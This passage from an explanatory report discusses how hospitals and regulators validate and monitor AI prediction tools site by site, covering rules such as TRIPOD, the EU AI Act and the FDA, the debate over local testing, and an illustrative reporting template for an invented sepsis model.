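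Use of AI has meanwhile kept growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that writes notes from recordings of medical visits. Validating this software locally takes more work than validating a sepsis model, because a person has to compare each sampled note with the recording.

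### What the rules require

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 official frameworks emphasized maintenance and monitoring. But few rules require anyone to publish results for each site.

| Rule or guideline | Status | Site-level results |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-Cluster | Research reporting guideline, 2023 | Publish how performance varied between sites |
| TRIPOD+AI | Research reporting guideline, 2024 | Publish the variation if the study examined it |
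| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work on real-world performance | Request for comment, September 2025 | Neither publish nor keep |
| US health-software certification | Applied from 2025; removal proposed in December 2025 | Show users any local results that exist |
| Joint Commission certification | Voluntary, since June 2026 | Keep, as part of monitoring |
| EU AI Act | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Keep performance data, with no duty to separate sites |
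| US bank model-risk guidance | Issued in 2011 | Keep results for each model, with no specific duty for branches |

The two TRIPOD guidelines are checklists for researchers who publish prediction models. TRIPOD-Cluster covers studies whose data come from several hospitals, regions or earlier studies, and TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models in general, including those that use machine learning. Journals can require the checklists, but the checklists don't apply to a vendor or hospital that publishes no study.

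The FDA regulates medical devices, including many AI products. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request imposes no requirements.

The US certification rules for health-record software required developers to give users certain facts about predictive tools, including any available information on how well a tool performs on local data, but did not require anyone to test a tool locally. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a buyer should check whether they still apply and ask for the same facts in the contract.

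In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant, certification is voluntary, and the standards include monitoring and validating safety performance. A certificate may indicate that a hospital has a sound process, but patients cannot use it to find out how often the hospital's AI is wrong.

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. According to the summary in *Article 10* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, training and test data must reflect the setting where the system will be used. That could help a hospital whose patients differ from the developer's, but the requirement covers the data used to train and test the product and does not call for a separate test at every hospital.

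The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals and employers, to monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months and report risks. Article 72 does not require providers to separate the results by site or to publish them. It also exempts police forces' sensitive operational data, which could leave gaps in the record of a system such as a gunshot detector.

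The EU postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The same dates apply to deployers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Including a column for each site in that template would do more to get local results monitored than anything now in Article 72.

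Some sites will remain outside these rules longer, or permanently. The law firm Cooley gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. It also explains that a vendor can keep selling a product without additional obligations if it was lawfully on the market before the rules start and its design doesn't materially change. A hospital that first installs such a product in 2029 could therefore get no benefit from the new duties. In factories, most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which the EU's Machinery Regulation covers instead.

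The American bank guidance, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks to validate models before use, compare predictions with outcomes and document the results. A bank could follow it by producing one set of results for a credit model used in all its branches.

A contract can go further than any of these rules, as New York's borough-by-borough agreement with ShotSpotter does.

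### The dispute over local validation

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that hospitals should always test the models they buy or build locally. Shah says a model based purely on biology should work everywhere, but one that depends on how a hospital operates, such as a model for sepsis or readmissions, is "guaranteed to behave differently in a new context". On this view, good results at other hospitals don't show that a model will work at the next one. Shah wants hospitals to share instructions for training and testing local models instead of searching for one model that works everywhere.

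The variation in sepsis results between hospitals supports this argument, but the division between biology and operations is less clear than Shah suggests. A mammogram shows biology, yet the cancer detector Blum and colleagues tested performed differently on different devices. Models that interpret medical images therefore need local tests too.

Critics reply that many hospitals can't do this testing. According to Healthcare Dive, local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had developed their own models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that Nong and colleagues suggest other hospitals may lack the money, technical skills or financial incentive to test, or may think that nobody requires it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing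 their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that rural hospitals were already less likely to use these models. A strict testing rule could widen that gap.

More funding would not give a hospital more cases to test on. A hospital with 33 sepsis patients a year would still have a margin of error of 17 percentage points after a full year of perfect testing. If the law required a test, many such hospitals would get results too uncertain to justify approval or rejection, and some would treat a lucky pass as proof of safety.

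Sharing the work of evaluation can give a small hospital skills it lacks. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* describes how Catalonia provides evaluation as a national service to the teams that deliver care, though the service's structures are still at an early stage. UPMC has built a platform that tests outside vendors' products on its own anonymised patient data. Results from shared testing apply to a small hospital only if the testers use its data or data from very similar hospitals.

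*Federated evaluation* avoids the need to move patient records. Every hospital runs the same test and sends only its counts to a coordinator, who fits a multilevel model to them. Suppose the average sensitivity is 60% and the between-site standard deviation is 5 points. For a hospital with 33 cases, partial pooling reduces the margin of error from 17 points to about 8.5. As with any partial pooling, the adjusted estimate is least reliable at sites where the system has failed. The method also requires every hospital to use the same definition of a true case.

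Another option is to make vendors responsible, since they can spread the cost over many customers. Epic has developed software that lets hospitals test and monitor AI models on their own data, according to an article from UC San Diego. The software automates data mapping, which an Epic executive calls the most time-consuming part of validation. This reduces the need for specialist staff but doesn't solve the shortage of cases. A vendor also has a conflict of interest when it helps decide what counts as an error, as with ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy figure. A hospital should therefore insist on seeing the raw counts and on agreeing to the definitions.

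The critics are right that small sites cannot measure sensitivity precisely, but this is a weak argument against all local validation. Almost any site can check its data connection, count its alerts, measure its specificity and review some of its missed cases by hand, while leaving the sensitivity estimate to a group of similar sites. A hospital that cannot manage even these local checks would have no way to notice if the system stopped working.

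### A reporting template

The following one-page template has two parts. Its entries describe an invented sepsis model used at 20 hospitals. The first part covers the whole deployment.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and period | Version 2.1, January to December; no updates |
| True case | Sepsis-3 onset within 8 hours of the score; each encounter counts once |
| Outcomes for unflagged patients | Same record search as for flagged patients, plus a random audit of 50 per site |
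| Rules set before the results | Floor of 50% sensitivity; inspect at 20% probability of being below it; suspend at 80% |
| Sites | 22 invited, 21 started, 20 still running; last results of the stopped site attached |
| Average sensitivity | Case-weighted 61%, site-weighted 60% |
| Differences between sites | Standard deviation 5 points; prediction interval for a new site 49% to 71% |
| Weakest sites | About 1 of 20 estimated to be below the floor |

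The second part has a row for every site, of which three appear here.

| | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters received | 12,400 | 1,150 | 4,000 |
| Encounters scored | 12,100 | 1,040 | 3,700 |
| Encounters scored, with known outcome | 12,000 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| Local threshold | 31 | 25 | 28 |
| True cases flagged | 248 of 400 | 15 of 33 | 48 of 120 |
| Raw sensitivity | 62% | 45% | 40% |
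| Adjusted sensitivity (95% interval) | 62% (57% to 66%) | 56% (48% to 65%) | 49% (42% to 55%) |
| Probability of being below the floor | under 1% | 7% | 63% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 4.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| CUSUM alarms | None | None | One, in September |
| Action | Continue | Continue; review the 18 missed cases | Inspect |
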